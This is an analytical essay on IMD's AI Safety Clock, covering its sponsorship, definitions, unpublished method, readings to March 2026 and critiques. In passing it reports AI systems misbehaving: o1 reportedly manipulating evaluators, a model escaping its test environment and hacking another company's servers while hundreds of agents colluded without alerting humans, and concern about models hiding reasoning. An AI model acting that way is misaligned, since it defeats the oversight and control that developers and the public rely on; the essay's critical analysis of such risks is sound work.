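# The IMD AI Safety Clock and IMD's advice on AI risk and regulation

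## What the Clock claims to measure and how it is set

The AI Safety Clock is a symbolic dial that IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, has run since September 2024. It shows the time as minutes to midnight, and midnight represents the point at which artificial intelligence outside human control could do serious harm to humanity. IMD moves the hand closer to midnight as AI systems become more capable, act more independently and gain more influence over the world around them. It treats laws and company safety policies as slowing that movement. The Clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and stood at 18 in March 2026. IMD says on its *AI Safety Clock* page that it aims to inform the public, policymakers and business leaders about the risk. The Clock is modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to warn of nuclear war. IMD has no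 connection with the Bulletin, according to Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks*.

### IMD and the centre behind the Clock

IMD mostly teaches executives. Executive education brought in 87% of its operating revenue of CHF 171.8 million in 2024, according to IMD's *Financial Information*. IMD was formed in 1990 when two management schools merged, one that Alcan had founded in Geneva and one that Nestlé had founded in Lausanne. Management scholars produce the Clock. Michael Wade, who introduced it, is Professor of Strategy and Digital and has written ten books. Konstantinos Trantopoulos, who writes updates with him, is a research fellow with a doctorate in strategic management from ETH Zurich. He also advises large companies, private equity investors and government agencies.

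Wade directs the Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation, which runs the Clock. IMD lists four subjects for the centre: predicting technology trends, setting up "digital and AI transformation" in companies, adapting people and culture to it, and, last, the responsible and sustainable impact of the technology. So AI risk is a small part of what the centre does. On its *Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation* page, IMD offers to prepare executives "to take advantage of digital opportunities, especially AI".

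The centre dates from June 2024, when IMD (2024) merged its Global Center for Digital Business Transformation with its Artificial Intelligence Initiative and named the new centre after its sponsor, TONOMUS. TONOMUS is the technology subsidiary of NEOM, a giant Saudi development project in the Tabuk region. IMD disclosed few terms. The grant would pay for "new independent research", Wade would hold a TONOMUS professorship, and an advisory board with three members from each side would oversee the centre. IMD later thanked TONOMUS for supporting the centre "and its faculty chair", so the money helped to fund Wade's own post. His biography for IMD's podcast episode *The launch of the AI safety clock* still lists an earlier chair named after Cisco. A few weeks after the grant, in another IMD podcast, *Cognitive technology and smart thinking redefining city living*, Wade interviewed Joseph Bradley,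 the chief executive of TONOMUS, about the city the company was building (Wade and Bradley, 2024).

It is unclear how much TONOMUS gave, or for how long, because IMD announced the grant without a sum or a duration and left it out of its summary of the 2024 finances. IMD sometimes discloses such figures. In September 2024, the month the Clock launched, IMD (2024) announced that an alumnus, Douglas Geertz, had given CHF 5 million to endow a chair in geopolitics and business.

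The sponsor's name has since been removed. IMD (2025) still used it in the Clock update of 19 September, with a disclaimer that TONOMUS did not necessarily hold or endorse the authors' views. IMD (2026) used neither the name nor the disclaimer in the update of 16 March, which suggests that the change came in the six months between them. The centre's page no longer thanks TONOMUS, and IMD's site uses the new name without explaining the change. Semafor's *Saudi's NEOM creates new unit to boost oversight*, from January 2026, describes layoffs, construction delays and cost overruns at NEOM. These problems may have contributed to the change, but the only evidence for a link is the timing.

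### The launch and the dial

In its September 2024 launch statement, IMD (2024) said that a team of experts at the centre had evaluated the factors behind AI risk and set the Clock at 29 minutes to midnight. Wade said the world was moving "from a time of medium risk to one of high risk" but had not passed the point of no return.

The Clock runs from 11 p.m. to midnight, as IMD (2024) explained in December, so each minute is about 1.7% of the dial. At launch it stood at 29 minutes to midnight, which means that 31 of its 60 minutes, or 52%, had already gone. That is why Wade could write in an October essay for TIME that the world was "about halfway there".

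IMD explains what midnight means but not what 23:00 means, so it is unclear where "halfway" is measured from. The starting point might be the first computers or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and "halfway" would be a different claim in each case. Without a defined starting point, readers can learn from the Clock that IMD thinks the danger has grown since the last update, but not what share of the distance to midnight we have covered.

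IMD partly concedes this. On the Clock page, it compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery when "we're not even sure if a ticket exists", and in September 2025 it called the Clock "a signal of trends". Both statements are sensible given the uncertainty, but they are hard to reconcile with "about halfway there", or with Wade's assurance in the same TIME essay that his warning rested on "hard data".

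### Uncontrolled AGI and the three dimensions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The end point of IMD's clock is *uncontrolled* AGI, which IMD defines twice on the same page. The short definition covers autonomous AI systems that "operate without human oversight and could potentially cause significant harm". The longer, stricter definition requires a system to excel at cognitive tasks, show a high level of autonomy and adaptability, carry out complex operations unsupervised "across a wide range of environments", and be able to act physically.

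The short definition does not require generality, so a fairly stupid machine can meet it. A general-purpose robot that works all day without supervision but stops the moment its owner tells it to would satisfy every clause of the long definition, though most people would not call it uncontrolled. IMD's definitions mostly describe systems that operate unsupervised, which is a weaker condition than being impossible to stop.

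IMD divides the danger into three dimensions. Sophistication is how advanced AI is "in reasoning and problem-solving". Autonomy is its ability "to function independently without human input". Execution is how far it can act on the physical world, which for IMD includes "infrastructure, social networks, and even weapons".

IMD tracks all three dimensions because each makes the others more dangerous. In its example, an AI that can spot vulnerabilities in financial markets could, if it were also autonomous, exploit them before any human knew. Execution matters because even a highly capable and independent AI "poses a limited risk if it cannot execute its plans". If the same system runs an energy grid or a transport network, IMD sees a possibility of mass casualties. The argument implies that most of the danger disappears if any one dimension is close to zero, however high the other two are.

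That seems broadly right. The definitions get harder to apply when one tries them on particular systems.

By IMD's reasoning, a model that only answers questions when asked and cannot act on its conclusions poses limited risk, however sophisticated it is. It also fails both definitions of uncontrolled AGI. But its answers can still affect the world through the people who read them. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade put misinformation and manipulation first among the risks of uncontrolled AGI, and mentioned studies in which chatbots had influenced people's moral judgements. At the Clock's launch, IMD also named new models and chips among the developments that move the hand forward, whether or not they are connected to anything. This is defensible because a developer can give a question-answering model tools that let it act, but it means the Clock partly tracks the supply of components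 that could be used to build uncontrolled AGI.

A narrow autonomous drone is the reverse case. Suppose it can navigate to a target and strike it without a pilot, but can do nothing else. It has autonomy within that task and plenty of execution, but it doesn't meet the long definition because it cannot reason across domains. It meets the short one if nobody is supervising it. IMD counts drones as evidence in any case. Its March 2026 update reports that Ukraine made 4.5 million drones in 2025, about twice the 2.2 million made in 2024, and that AI navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These grim numbers bear much more on execution than on loss of control, since a drone that hits its target more often is, if anything, doing what its owner wants more reliably.

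The hardest case is a group of software agents that breaks into computer systems but has no body. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes a similar incident, which Tang had also written about in July. A model under test at OpenAI got out of its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents colluded, and none of them tried to notify a human. The agents clearly had sophistication and autonomy, but whether they also had execution depends on which of IMD's descriptions one uses.

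| Source | Description of the third dimension | Would the hacking agents count? |
|---|---|---|
| IMD, Clock page, short definition | Interaction with the physical world, "including infrastructure, social networks, and even weapons" | Probably |
| IMD, Clock page, answer on defining uncontrolled AGI | "the ability to perform physical tasks" | No |
| IMD, Clock page, answer on why execution matters | "controlling infrastructure, manipulating markets, or disrupting systems" | Yes |
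| TIME, October 2024 | "integration with physical systems" | Only if they reach such a system |
| IMD, December 2024 | "links between AI and critical infrastructure" | Only if they break into infrastructure |
| IMD, September 2025 | The ability to "act on and influence the physical world" | Only indirectly |

In its September 2025 update, IMD discusses AI models that carry out cyberattacks under "autonomy" and uses "execution" mainly for robots, weapons and infrastructure. Yet in the same update Misiek Piskorski, IMD's dean of executive education, speaks of AI that can "execute decisions in both digital and physical domains".

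The wide reading is better, because an intruder can shut down a hospital's computers or empty a bank account without a physical body. But it creates problems for the Clock. Nearly any agent with an internet connection then has some power of execution, the line between execution and autonomy blurs, and humanoid robots, which IMD discusses at length, become less important.

### What happens at midnight

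Descriptions of the end of the dial also vary. In the launch statement, it was the point when uncontrolled AGI "could inflict significant harm on humanity". About six weeks later, in *AI on the brink*, Wade described it as the moment when AI "could slip beyond our control". In TIME, it was the tipping point at which uncontrolled AGI "could bring about existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. In September 2025, IMD described it as the moment when uncontrolled AGI "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests". A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from what people want. By March 2026, the wording was again close to the original: a tipping point where such AI "could be dangerous for humanity".

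These are different events, and one can happen without the other. A laboratory could lose control of a system that never hurts anyone, and a government could do enormous harm with AI it fully controls. The September 2025 wording also describes uncontrolled AGI as *becoming* uncontrollable, which makes sense only if "uncontrolled" means unsupervised.

Whether the incident that Tang describes counts as midnight depends on which definition is used. AI did slip beyond its makers' control that summer, so the incident was a small-scale case of midnight under Wade's wording of November 2024. It was nowhere near midnight under the launch wording, because breaking into one company's servers is not significant harm to humanity. That harm-based wording is the fairest one to hold IMD to, since the school started with it and has returned to it. But every version contains the word "could", so midnight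 might arrive when a dangerous system first exists, perhaps with nobody noticing, or only when the harm is close. IMD has not described what it would need to see before setting the Clock to 24:00.

### How IMD sets the hand

IMD gathers information through what it calls a proprietary dashboard, which tracks over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds along with expert reports. Staff add desk research by hand. They follow technical developments in large language models, AI chips, agents, robotics, weapons and critical infrastructure. IMD says it emphasizes language models because they can do many things, while a program such as AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. For governance, staff follow national and international rules, voluntary guidelines, and the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. IMD treats voluntary guidelines differently from binding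 law because it thinks the guidelines may later become law, but it does not explain how the treatment differs.

The press received a slightly different account at the launch. According to the version in Electronics Media, *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, IMD had analysed technologies and announcements "from over 3,500 companies and governments". This figure is close enough to 3,470 that both may refer to the same list, but the 3,470 are news feeds, not companies and governments, and IMD has not published the list.

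IMD relies on expert judgement to turn this material into a time. It defends mixing data and opinion by citing forecasting research showing that combining assessments from people with diverse expertise improves accuracy, especially when each person works independently. This is sound as a general claim, but it supports the Clock only if IMD actually works that way. IMD does not name its assessors, say how many there are, or explain whether they write down a number before they talk to each other. It refers to "independent experts" on the Clock page but credits a team at its own centre in the launch statement. It also admits that "few, if any, true experts exist in the AGI risk space".

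IMD dismisses the vast majority of AGI predictions as "speculative opinions" and calls its own approach more rigorous. Its examples include Elon Musk's estimate of a 20–30% chance of an existential catastrophe and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years. Yet in the same answer, IMD says that it systematically analyses a collection of such opinions. They therefore also feed into the Clock, though an outsider cannot work out how much weight they get.

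Wade wrote in November 2024 that the Clock moves away from midnight each time meaningful guardrails are introduced. He said Europe's AI Act had helped move it back, while the California governor's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, had moved it closer. The published readings show neither movement, and every change in them so far has been towards midnight. The AI Act was in force before the Clock existed, so it can only have made the first reading further from midnight than it would otherwise have been. The veto came just after the launch, and the reading in Wade's article was still 29 minutes to midnight. IMD did list the veto among the developments behind the next move, that December.

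On the Clock page and in the updates of December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026, IMD does not explain how it converts evidence into minutes. These sources contain no formula, weights, scores for the three dimensions, list of experts, or rule for how much regulation would move the Clock back by a minute. The September 2025 update has a table that follows each dimension through the first year, but its cells contain phrases such as "Early signs of agents" rather than numbers. IMD describes the whitepaper that accompanies the 18-minute reading as an overview of AI developments. On the Clock page, IMD calls quantitative metrics "central to the clock's analysis", but its statement elsewhere on the page that "we aspire to quantify AGI" fits the published evidence better.

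This matters because the same evidence gives different times under different rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dimension runs from 0 to 1, with sophistication at 0.5, autonomy at 0.5 and execution at 0.2, and a new model raises sophistication to 0.8. If IMD averaged the three, the total would go from 0.4 to 0.5 and the hand would move six minutes on a 60-minute dial. If it multiplied them, in line with its own argument about execution, the total would go from 0.05 to 0.08 and the hand would move a little under two minutes. If it used only the lowest score, the hand would not move.

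IMD came closest to stating a rule in March 2026, when it wrote that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on "whether certain thresholds are crossed". It mentioned agent systems that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems, and the growing role of AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. IMD set no numerical threshold for any of these. For instance, the colluding agents in Tang's account look like coordination between AI systems, but IMD never said how much coordination would count.

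IMD promised at the outset to update its methodology regularly, but the public description does not reflect any updates it may have made. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page gave the same account of the method, including the 3,470 news feeds, when the reading was 24 minutes in 2025 and later when it was 18 minutes. The later version still introduces the Clock as "the first release of an ongoing project" and describes OpenAI's o1 model, from September 2024, as "recently introduced". It still counts SB 1047 among crucial regulatory initiatives, long after the veto that IMD blamed for moving the Clock's hand. It also presents Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of good practice, although IMD reported in its own March 2026 update that Anthropic was replacing that policy with nonbinding commitments.

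## The readings from September 2024 to March 2026 and the reasons given

IMD has published five readings, each closer to midnight than the one before. The hand has moved 11 minutes in just under 18 months.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Time on the dial | Move (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | 23:31 | – |
| 18 December 2024 | 26 | 23:34 | 3 |
| 25 February 2025 | 24 | 23:36 | 2 |
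| 19 September 2025 | 20 | 23:40 | 4 |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | 23:42 | 2 |

### What IMD cited for each move

In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, his October 2024 essay for TIME, Wade wrote that AI "remains largely under human control" and did not yet run energy grids, financial markets or weapons by itself. His examples of AI's sophistication included passing business school exams and Amazon's coding interviews, and his examples of its independence were self-driving cars and YouTube's recommendations. IMD therefore started the Clock with 31 minutes of the dial already used and 29 left, before agents or robots played a significant role.

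IMD moved the clock to 26 minutes in December 2024, citing progress in sophistication, autonomy and execution. On sophistication, it discussed OpenAI's o1, which reasons in steps and had reportedly tried to manipulate its evaluators in controlled experiments, and open models such as Nvidia's NVLM 1.0. On autonomy, it noted that Anthropic had released a trial feature that lets its Claude model move a cursor, click and type, and that Microsoft had unveiled ten agents for business software. The evidence on execution was mostly military. OpenAI had agreed to work on counter-drone systems with the weapons maker Anduril, Anthropic had arranged to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta had opened its Llama model to military use. On regulation, IMD pointed to the veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and to the deregulation it expected from President-elect Trump.

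Much of this had not happened yet. OpenAI planned to launch its "Operator" agent in January and to have its own chips by 2026, and Trump was not yet in office. Counting plans is reasonable for a risk gauge, since a dangerous product due in a month is already a reason to worry. But if IMD counts a plan, it shouldn't move the hand again when the plan is carried out, unless the result is worse than it expected.

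IMD seems to have reused some of its reasons from one reading to the next. It gave five for the February 2025 move to 24 minutes: cheap open models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek; autonomous agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity; massive American and Chinese investment; deregulation under Trump; and a corporate turn from safety to rapid commercialization. That spring, IMD's Clock page said the investment mattered because the race between the two countries was "reducing incentives for safety and ethics". Most of that is a fair reading of the period, but the December list already included deregulation and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 IMD cited deregulation again, noting that Trump had revoked Biden-era safety orders on his first day in office, more than a year earlier.

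The four-minute move of September 2025 is the largest so far. Under sophistication, IMD cited OpenAI's GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which builds interactive simulated worlds, and a new "Hierarchical Reasoning Model". Under autonomy, it listed software that companies use to build and supervise fleets of agents, the bank Wells Fargo's decision to deploy agents company-wide, and models that could carry out cyberattacks instead of only advising on them. Under execution, it listed a humanoid robot store in China, Ukraine's arms build-up and the uncrewed vehicles in China's military parade. On regulation, it cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which in IMD's view put acceleration ahead of caution.

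The move covered nearly seven months, but every development in that account that IMD dated to a particular month happened in August 2025. August may just have been busy, or whoever sets the clock may give more weight to recent news.

In March 2026, IMD justified the move to 18 minutes by citing flagship models from four companies within 25 days, agents built into Windows and Google's office software, humanoid robots in factories and a Pentagon push to use AI in war. On regulation, it described a split, with the European Union enforcing its AI Act while Washington tried to override state laws. It wrote that the "most defining shift" was that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". IMD had used the same words about agentic AI six months earlier to help explain the previous move, so although agents surely spread further in between, the shift it described was not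 new in March.

### The pace of the hand

In September 2025 IMD wrote that the Clock had advanced nine minutes in 12 months, "highlighting the accelerating pace of risk escalation". But nine minutes in a year is an average speed, and comparing different parts of the year suggests that the Clock's advance slowed.

| Move | Days since the previous reading | Minutes per month | Share of the remaining distance per month |
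|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 26 | 83 | 1.1 | 3.8% |
| 26 to 24 | 69 | 0.9 | 3.4% |
| 24 to 20 | 206 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 20 to 18 | 178 | 0.3 | 1.7% |

The hand was slowing when IMD wrote that sentence, and it slowed again afterwards. The move that IMD's headline called the "biggest leap yet" was twice as large as the previous one but came after an interval three times as long. If the hand had kept its first pace, it would have stood at about 10 minutes to midnight in March 2026 and reached midnight in early December that year.

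Some of these differences are too small to trust. IMD gave no day for the launch, so the first row uses 26 September 2024, the date in the name of the statement's banner image. If the launch was at the start of that month, the first rate drops to about 0.8 and the fall in rate between the first two moves disappears. IMD also publishes whole minutes, so any reading could be half a minute out. Pooling the moves is safer. The hand moved five minutes in the first five months and six minutes in the next twelve and a half. Even if all the rounding errors favoured IMD, the rate would be 0.8 minutes a month in the earlier period and 0.6 in the later one.

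The irregular dates of the updates are unlikely to explain the slowdown. IMD updates the Clock when it chooses, so a move may come some time after the events behind it, but such delays mostly shift minutes from one interval to the next. If the true pace had been steady over the whole period, the February 2025 reading would have been about two minutes too close to midnight, and IMD has never suggested that it was.

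A better reply is that each minute matters more near midnight. IMD doesn't claim this, but it is a natural way to read a countdown. Going from 4 minutes to 2 sounds worse than going from 29 to 27. The last column of the table allows for this by showing each move as a share of the distance still left. The move from 20 to 18 covered a tenth of that distance in almost six months, or 1.7% a month, less than half the rate of the first move.

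Even if risk doubles whenever the remaining minutes halve, the monthly increase in risk falls by about a third between the first move and the last. If risk quadruples whenever the minutes halve, the monthly increase is roughly constant, and only a steeper rule produces acceleration. IMD may have such a rule in mind, but then it should publish it, because nobody would guess it from a dial with evenly spaced minutes.

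The readings do not support the claim of acceleration. They also do not show that AI risk grew more slowly after early 2025, and IMD's own evidence hardly suggests that it did. IMD may have moved the clock more slowly because a clock with 20 minutes left cannot lose one every month for long.

### Whether regulation moves the hand both ways

Wade says on IMD's Clock page that effective regulations could "slow down or even reverse the clock's progress". In November 2024, he described for IMD how the clock had moved forward because of California's veto and back because of Europe's AI Act, but the readings show neither movement. He may have meant that each had shifted an internal assessment by less than a minute, or that the two had cancelled out. Either explanation would be consistent with the readings, but no outsider could check it.

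The veto is a strange example because SB 1047 had never taken effect. When Governor Newsom vetoed it, Californian companies had the same duties as the day before, so the veto could raise the risk only relative to an expectation that the bill would become law. Either IMD had already counted the bill as a partial safeguard when it set the Clock at 29, or Wade was describing a disappointment rather than a change in the danger.

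All four published moves have been forward, but so few moves are only weak evidence against Wade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set the Doomsday Clock back eight times and forward 18 times since 1947, according to ITWeb. If IMD's moves came in the same proportions and were independent of each other, four moves would still all be forward almost a quarter of the time.

When IMD explained the first three moves, it did not credit any new rule with lowering the risk. Its September 2025 table has a column for each dimension but none for regulation, and the entry under execution for February 2025 includes "Deregulation" and the "corporate shift from safety". But execution is about what AI can do, and revoking a safety order doesn't make robots more capable. IMD presumably listed deregulation there because it may let companies deploy robots sooner, but the table has no obvious place to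 show that a good law lowered the risk.

The March 2026 reading best supports Wade's claim. IMD reported that the EU had begun to enforce its bans on practices such as social scoring, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, and that Finland had become the first member state with full enforcement powers. It also reported that NIST, the US standards agency, had started an initiative on standards for AI agents. The clock's hand then made its slowest move yet. Regulation may well have held it back, but IMD didn't say that it had, though it could easily have stated how many minutes technology added and how many EU regulation took off.

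The AI Act's scope also limits how far EU regulation could move the clock back. IMD noted that the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even perfect enforcement would therefore not affect the drones and weapons that supply much of IMD's evidence on execution.

### Which of the March 2026 evidence concerns uncontrolled AGI

A development is relevant to the Clock if it makes uncontrolled AGI more likely or harder to stop. Much of what IMD collected for the March 2026 update is only loosely relevant by this standard, and some of it is irrelevant.

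The military evidence is the most mixed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to remove its safety guardrails for military use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to put its Grok model on classified networks without restrictions on its use. Fully autonomous weapons bear on human oversight, but mass surveillance is a different problem, since a government could carry it out with AI that obeys every order. IMD also cited Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, who placed leading models in simulated nuclear crises and found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That result is alarming, but because the experiment gave the models the decision, it is evidence about what might happen if a government did the same, and little evidence about whether a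 model could take the decision for itself.

A less dramatic but more relevant finding was that Anthropic's models had shown some ability to detect thoughts that researchers had injected into their internal states. IMD gave this one sentence, in which it worried that such self-monitoring could lead to hidden reasoning and deception. If a model can hide its reasoning, its supervisors may not know when to step in.

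IMD rightly counts new models towards sophistication, but it put a lot of weight on how many there were. Four rivals releasing flagship models within 25 days is a sign of fierce competition, but if the four are about equally good, the fourth adds little to what AI can do. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matters because the Chinese company released it openly, and a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. IMD instead emphasised how cheap and popular the Chinese models were. The new agents matter for autonomy, but less than a list of product launches suggests. Microsoft's research agent, for instance, runs in a secure sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can access.

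Chip deals are less directly connected to AI risk. Meta's agreements with AMD, worth over $100 billion, will buy computing power that could one day train more dangerous systems. But IMD concluded from the chip race that companies controlling both models and chips would have "decisive advantages", which is advice about corporate strategy.

Layoffs hardly belong among the reasons for a reading. Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company, cut more than 4,000 people and cited AI efficiencies, and Amazon eliminated 14,000 middle-management roles. These losses are serious for the people affected, but perfectly obedient AI could cause all of them. One could reasonably argue that a company with fewer managers has fewer people to notice when an AI agent goes wrong, but IMD didn't make that argument.

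Tesla plans a factory that would make up to 10 million humanoid robots a year by 2027. If the plan succeeded, it would give AI many physical bodies, so it has some bearing on execution. Chinese companies made nearly 90% of the humanoid robots sold in 2025, which matters commercially to Tesla but has no clear bearing on whether anyone can switch the robots off.

The two-minute move may still have been sensible. Better models, more agents and a military that wanted fewer restrictions would justify some movement even without the layoffs. But if the layoffs and sales figures contributed, the Clock partly measures how much AI news there is.

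### The signals for the next move

IMD's Clock page still showed 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026, and there was no sign of a later reading by early December. If the Clock had kept moving at even its slowest pace so far, it would have shown about 15 minutes by then.

In March, IMD had tied the next move mainly to thresholds rather than new models. New models had featured in every earlier move, and the change is an improvement because it tells readers what to look for. One signal was whether leading models would begin to show longer-term planning or coordination with other AI systems. According to Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, OpenAI and Google had disclosed by late September 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI's agents had coordinated over several months. On any ordinary reading, that is coordination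 between AI systems. Whether it was also long-term planning is less certain, since many short efforts can add up to months without any person or system having planned that far ahead.

Another signal was agents running continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight. OpenAI's agents did reach a second organisation, but as intruders. IMD presumably meant systems that companies deploy on purpose, in which case the incident doesn't settle whether this signal has appeared.

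IMD's remaining signal, the "growing role" of AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure, was not a useful threshold because, by IMD's own account, that role was already growing when IMD published the signal in March. Not every alarming report since then would count, either. Millar also describes a September report in which Anthropic set out how people had bypassed its safeguards for cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development. Those people were using AI for their own ends, which is a different danger from AI that nobody controls.

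IMD ended the March update by asking whether governance, security and oversight could mature as quickly as the technology. People in the industry have since grown more willing to say that these aren't keeping up. Tang reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July calling on the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined him. Amodei also promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. By the end of the month, *From a boom year on the stock market* (Borth, 2026) was describing 2026 as a year increasingly marked by security incidents and calls for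 regulation.

Calls for regulation don't put any rules in place. The promises about evaluators are more concrete, and IMD counts company safety policies, so these promises should weigh somewhat against moving the clock forward. They probably shouldn't weigh much, given that IMD had called Anthropic's retreat to nonbinding commitments earlier in the year "a striking shift".

On IMD's March criteria, there is a good case for moving the hand forward, mainly because of the coordination between agents. The page still showed 18 minutes in early September, but this proves little, since OpenAI had disclosed the incident only that July and IMD's last two updates came about six months apart. The lack of an update by December is harder to interpret. IMD promises to update the Clock "regularly or as developments necessitate", so the unchanged reading could mean either that IMD considered the summer's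 events and decided they did not necessitate a move, or that it had not reassessed the Clock at all.

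## Criticism of the clock format and IMD's replies

The technology site Gizmodo published the most detailed criticism of the Clock soon after Wade's essay appeared in TIME. Its writer complained that the clock is a worn-out image, that its reading is inscrutable, that no scientific work supports it, that Saudi money paid for it, and that fear of extreme AI is hype that hides real harm. Some of these complaints are much stronger than others. IMD's replies come mostly from the questions and answers on the Clock page, which were already online when the Gizmodo article appeared and so were not written in response to it.

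### A worn-out image

Gizmodo called the countdown to midnight a "once-powerful and now stale metaphor from the atomic age". The argument seems to be that people have seen the image too often to react to it, which makes it useless as a warning. IMD replies that the Doomsday Clock "has been effective in raising awareness about nuclear risks", but gives no evidence for this.

The clock image still gets attention. Newsday (2026) ran an Associated Press report on the Doomsday Clock's latest move, and Tang put an "AI Doomsday Clock" in a headline that September. In National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, says that nobody wants to think about nuclear war every day, and that the resetting each January gives people permission to think about it. This is a decent argument for an annual update, but it supports IMD's clock less because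 IMD updates it at irregular intervals.

Attention may not lead to action, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that concern rises when the subject is part of everyday life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the clock's image of midnight would be a poor way to mobilise people even if it were new. Their finding also makes IMD's use of layoffs in its March 2026 update look more sensible.

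A better criticism of the image is that a clock's hand normally moves only forward, and does so by itself, whereas Wade wants readers to believe that regulation can turn it back. He wrote in TIME that "we are not helpless" and then ended with "But the clock is ticking."

### What one minute means

Gizmodo used "inscrutable" in its headline but barely argued for it. The description is easy to support, since IMD doesn't publish how it converts evidence into minutes and outsiders therefore can't tell how much risk one minute represents. In December 2024 IMD called a three-minute move "a major bump" because the dial runs only from 11 p.m. to midnight. That shows the move was large relative to the dial, but not how much more dangerous the world had become.

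Borrowing the Doomsday Clock's format makes this worse, because readers who know the older clock are the most likely to misread IMD's. The Doomsday Clock has never been further from midnight than 17 minutes, its setting in 1991 after the Cold War ended. IMD presented its March 2026 reading of 18 minutes as grounds for vigilance, but on the Doomsday Clock it would be the most reassuring setting in that clock's history.

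Wade insisted in TIME that his warning was "not alarmism; it's based on hard data". Some of the inputs are hard data, such as counts of drones or model releases, and they support his claim that AI is advancing. But they don't show that the clock should read 29 minutes rather than 24 or 40. IMD is more modest on its own page, where it calls the reading "a symbolic representation", says "we do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI", and describes its numbers as a way to highlight trends and start discussions. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a symbolic reading can draw on hard data. But Wade's sentence makes a number that IMD chose by judgement seem as authoritative as the data.

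Critics of the Doomsday Clock have made the same objection for years. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complains of "faux precision" and says the clock "doesn't actually measure anything". The Conversation's *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* mentions a sceptical journalist who pointed out that the Bulletin had been moving its clock for 68 years without the world ending. This point is weaker than it sounds, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would have about even odds of getting through 68 years.

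No outcome would count against a reading of the clock. If AI did nothing terrible before 2040, a 2026 reading of 18 minutes to midnight would not be proved wrong, because midnight is only the point at which uncontrolled AGI *could* do serious harm. If disaster struck next month, IMD could fairly say that it had warned everyone. *Nuclear apocalypse or AI apocalypse?* (2024), a wry piece in the watch-trade magazine Europa Star, answered "Nobody knows" to its own question about what would happen if IMD's clock struck midnight.

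Nobody can properly score a single forecast such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction, but people can bet on it, compare it with other estimates and use it to make decisions. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, which is a reason to spend a great deal on prevention. The clock's reading of 18 minutes to midnight doesn't allow a similar calculation.

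IMD's best defence is that only the direction of the Clock's movement matters, and IMD (2025) did describe the Clock as a "metaphorical risk gauge". People can at least debate whether AI was riskier in March than in September, but an arrow would express that claim as well as a clock face does. To give the distance from midnight a meaning, IMD could publish a rough probability of serious harm within ten years alongside each reading.

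### The comparison with the Doomsday Clock

Gizmodo wrote that the older Doomsday Clock "may be inscrutable on the surface" but has "an army of impressive minds" behind it who publish constantly on the risks. It wrote that IMD's clock has "no such scientific backing". IMD says it already draws on a range of experts and plans to consult more specialists in AI and governance.

The Bulletin and IMD are very different institutions. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin in 1945. Its Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the Doomsday Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Board members present the result in public under their own names, whereas IMD doesn't name its assessors.

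The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published on 27 January, explains why the board set its clock closer to midnight than ever before. The board cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the coming expiry of New START (the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons), and record levels of carbon dioxide. It was also concerned about the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might escape the normal controls on growth. It listed steps that could move the clock back, such as new talks between the United States and Russia on their arsenals. A companion piece, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), covers AI in more depth.

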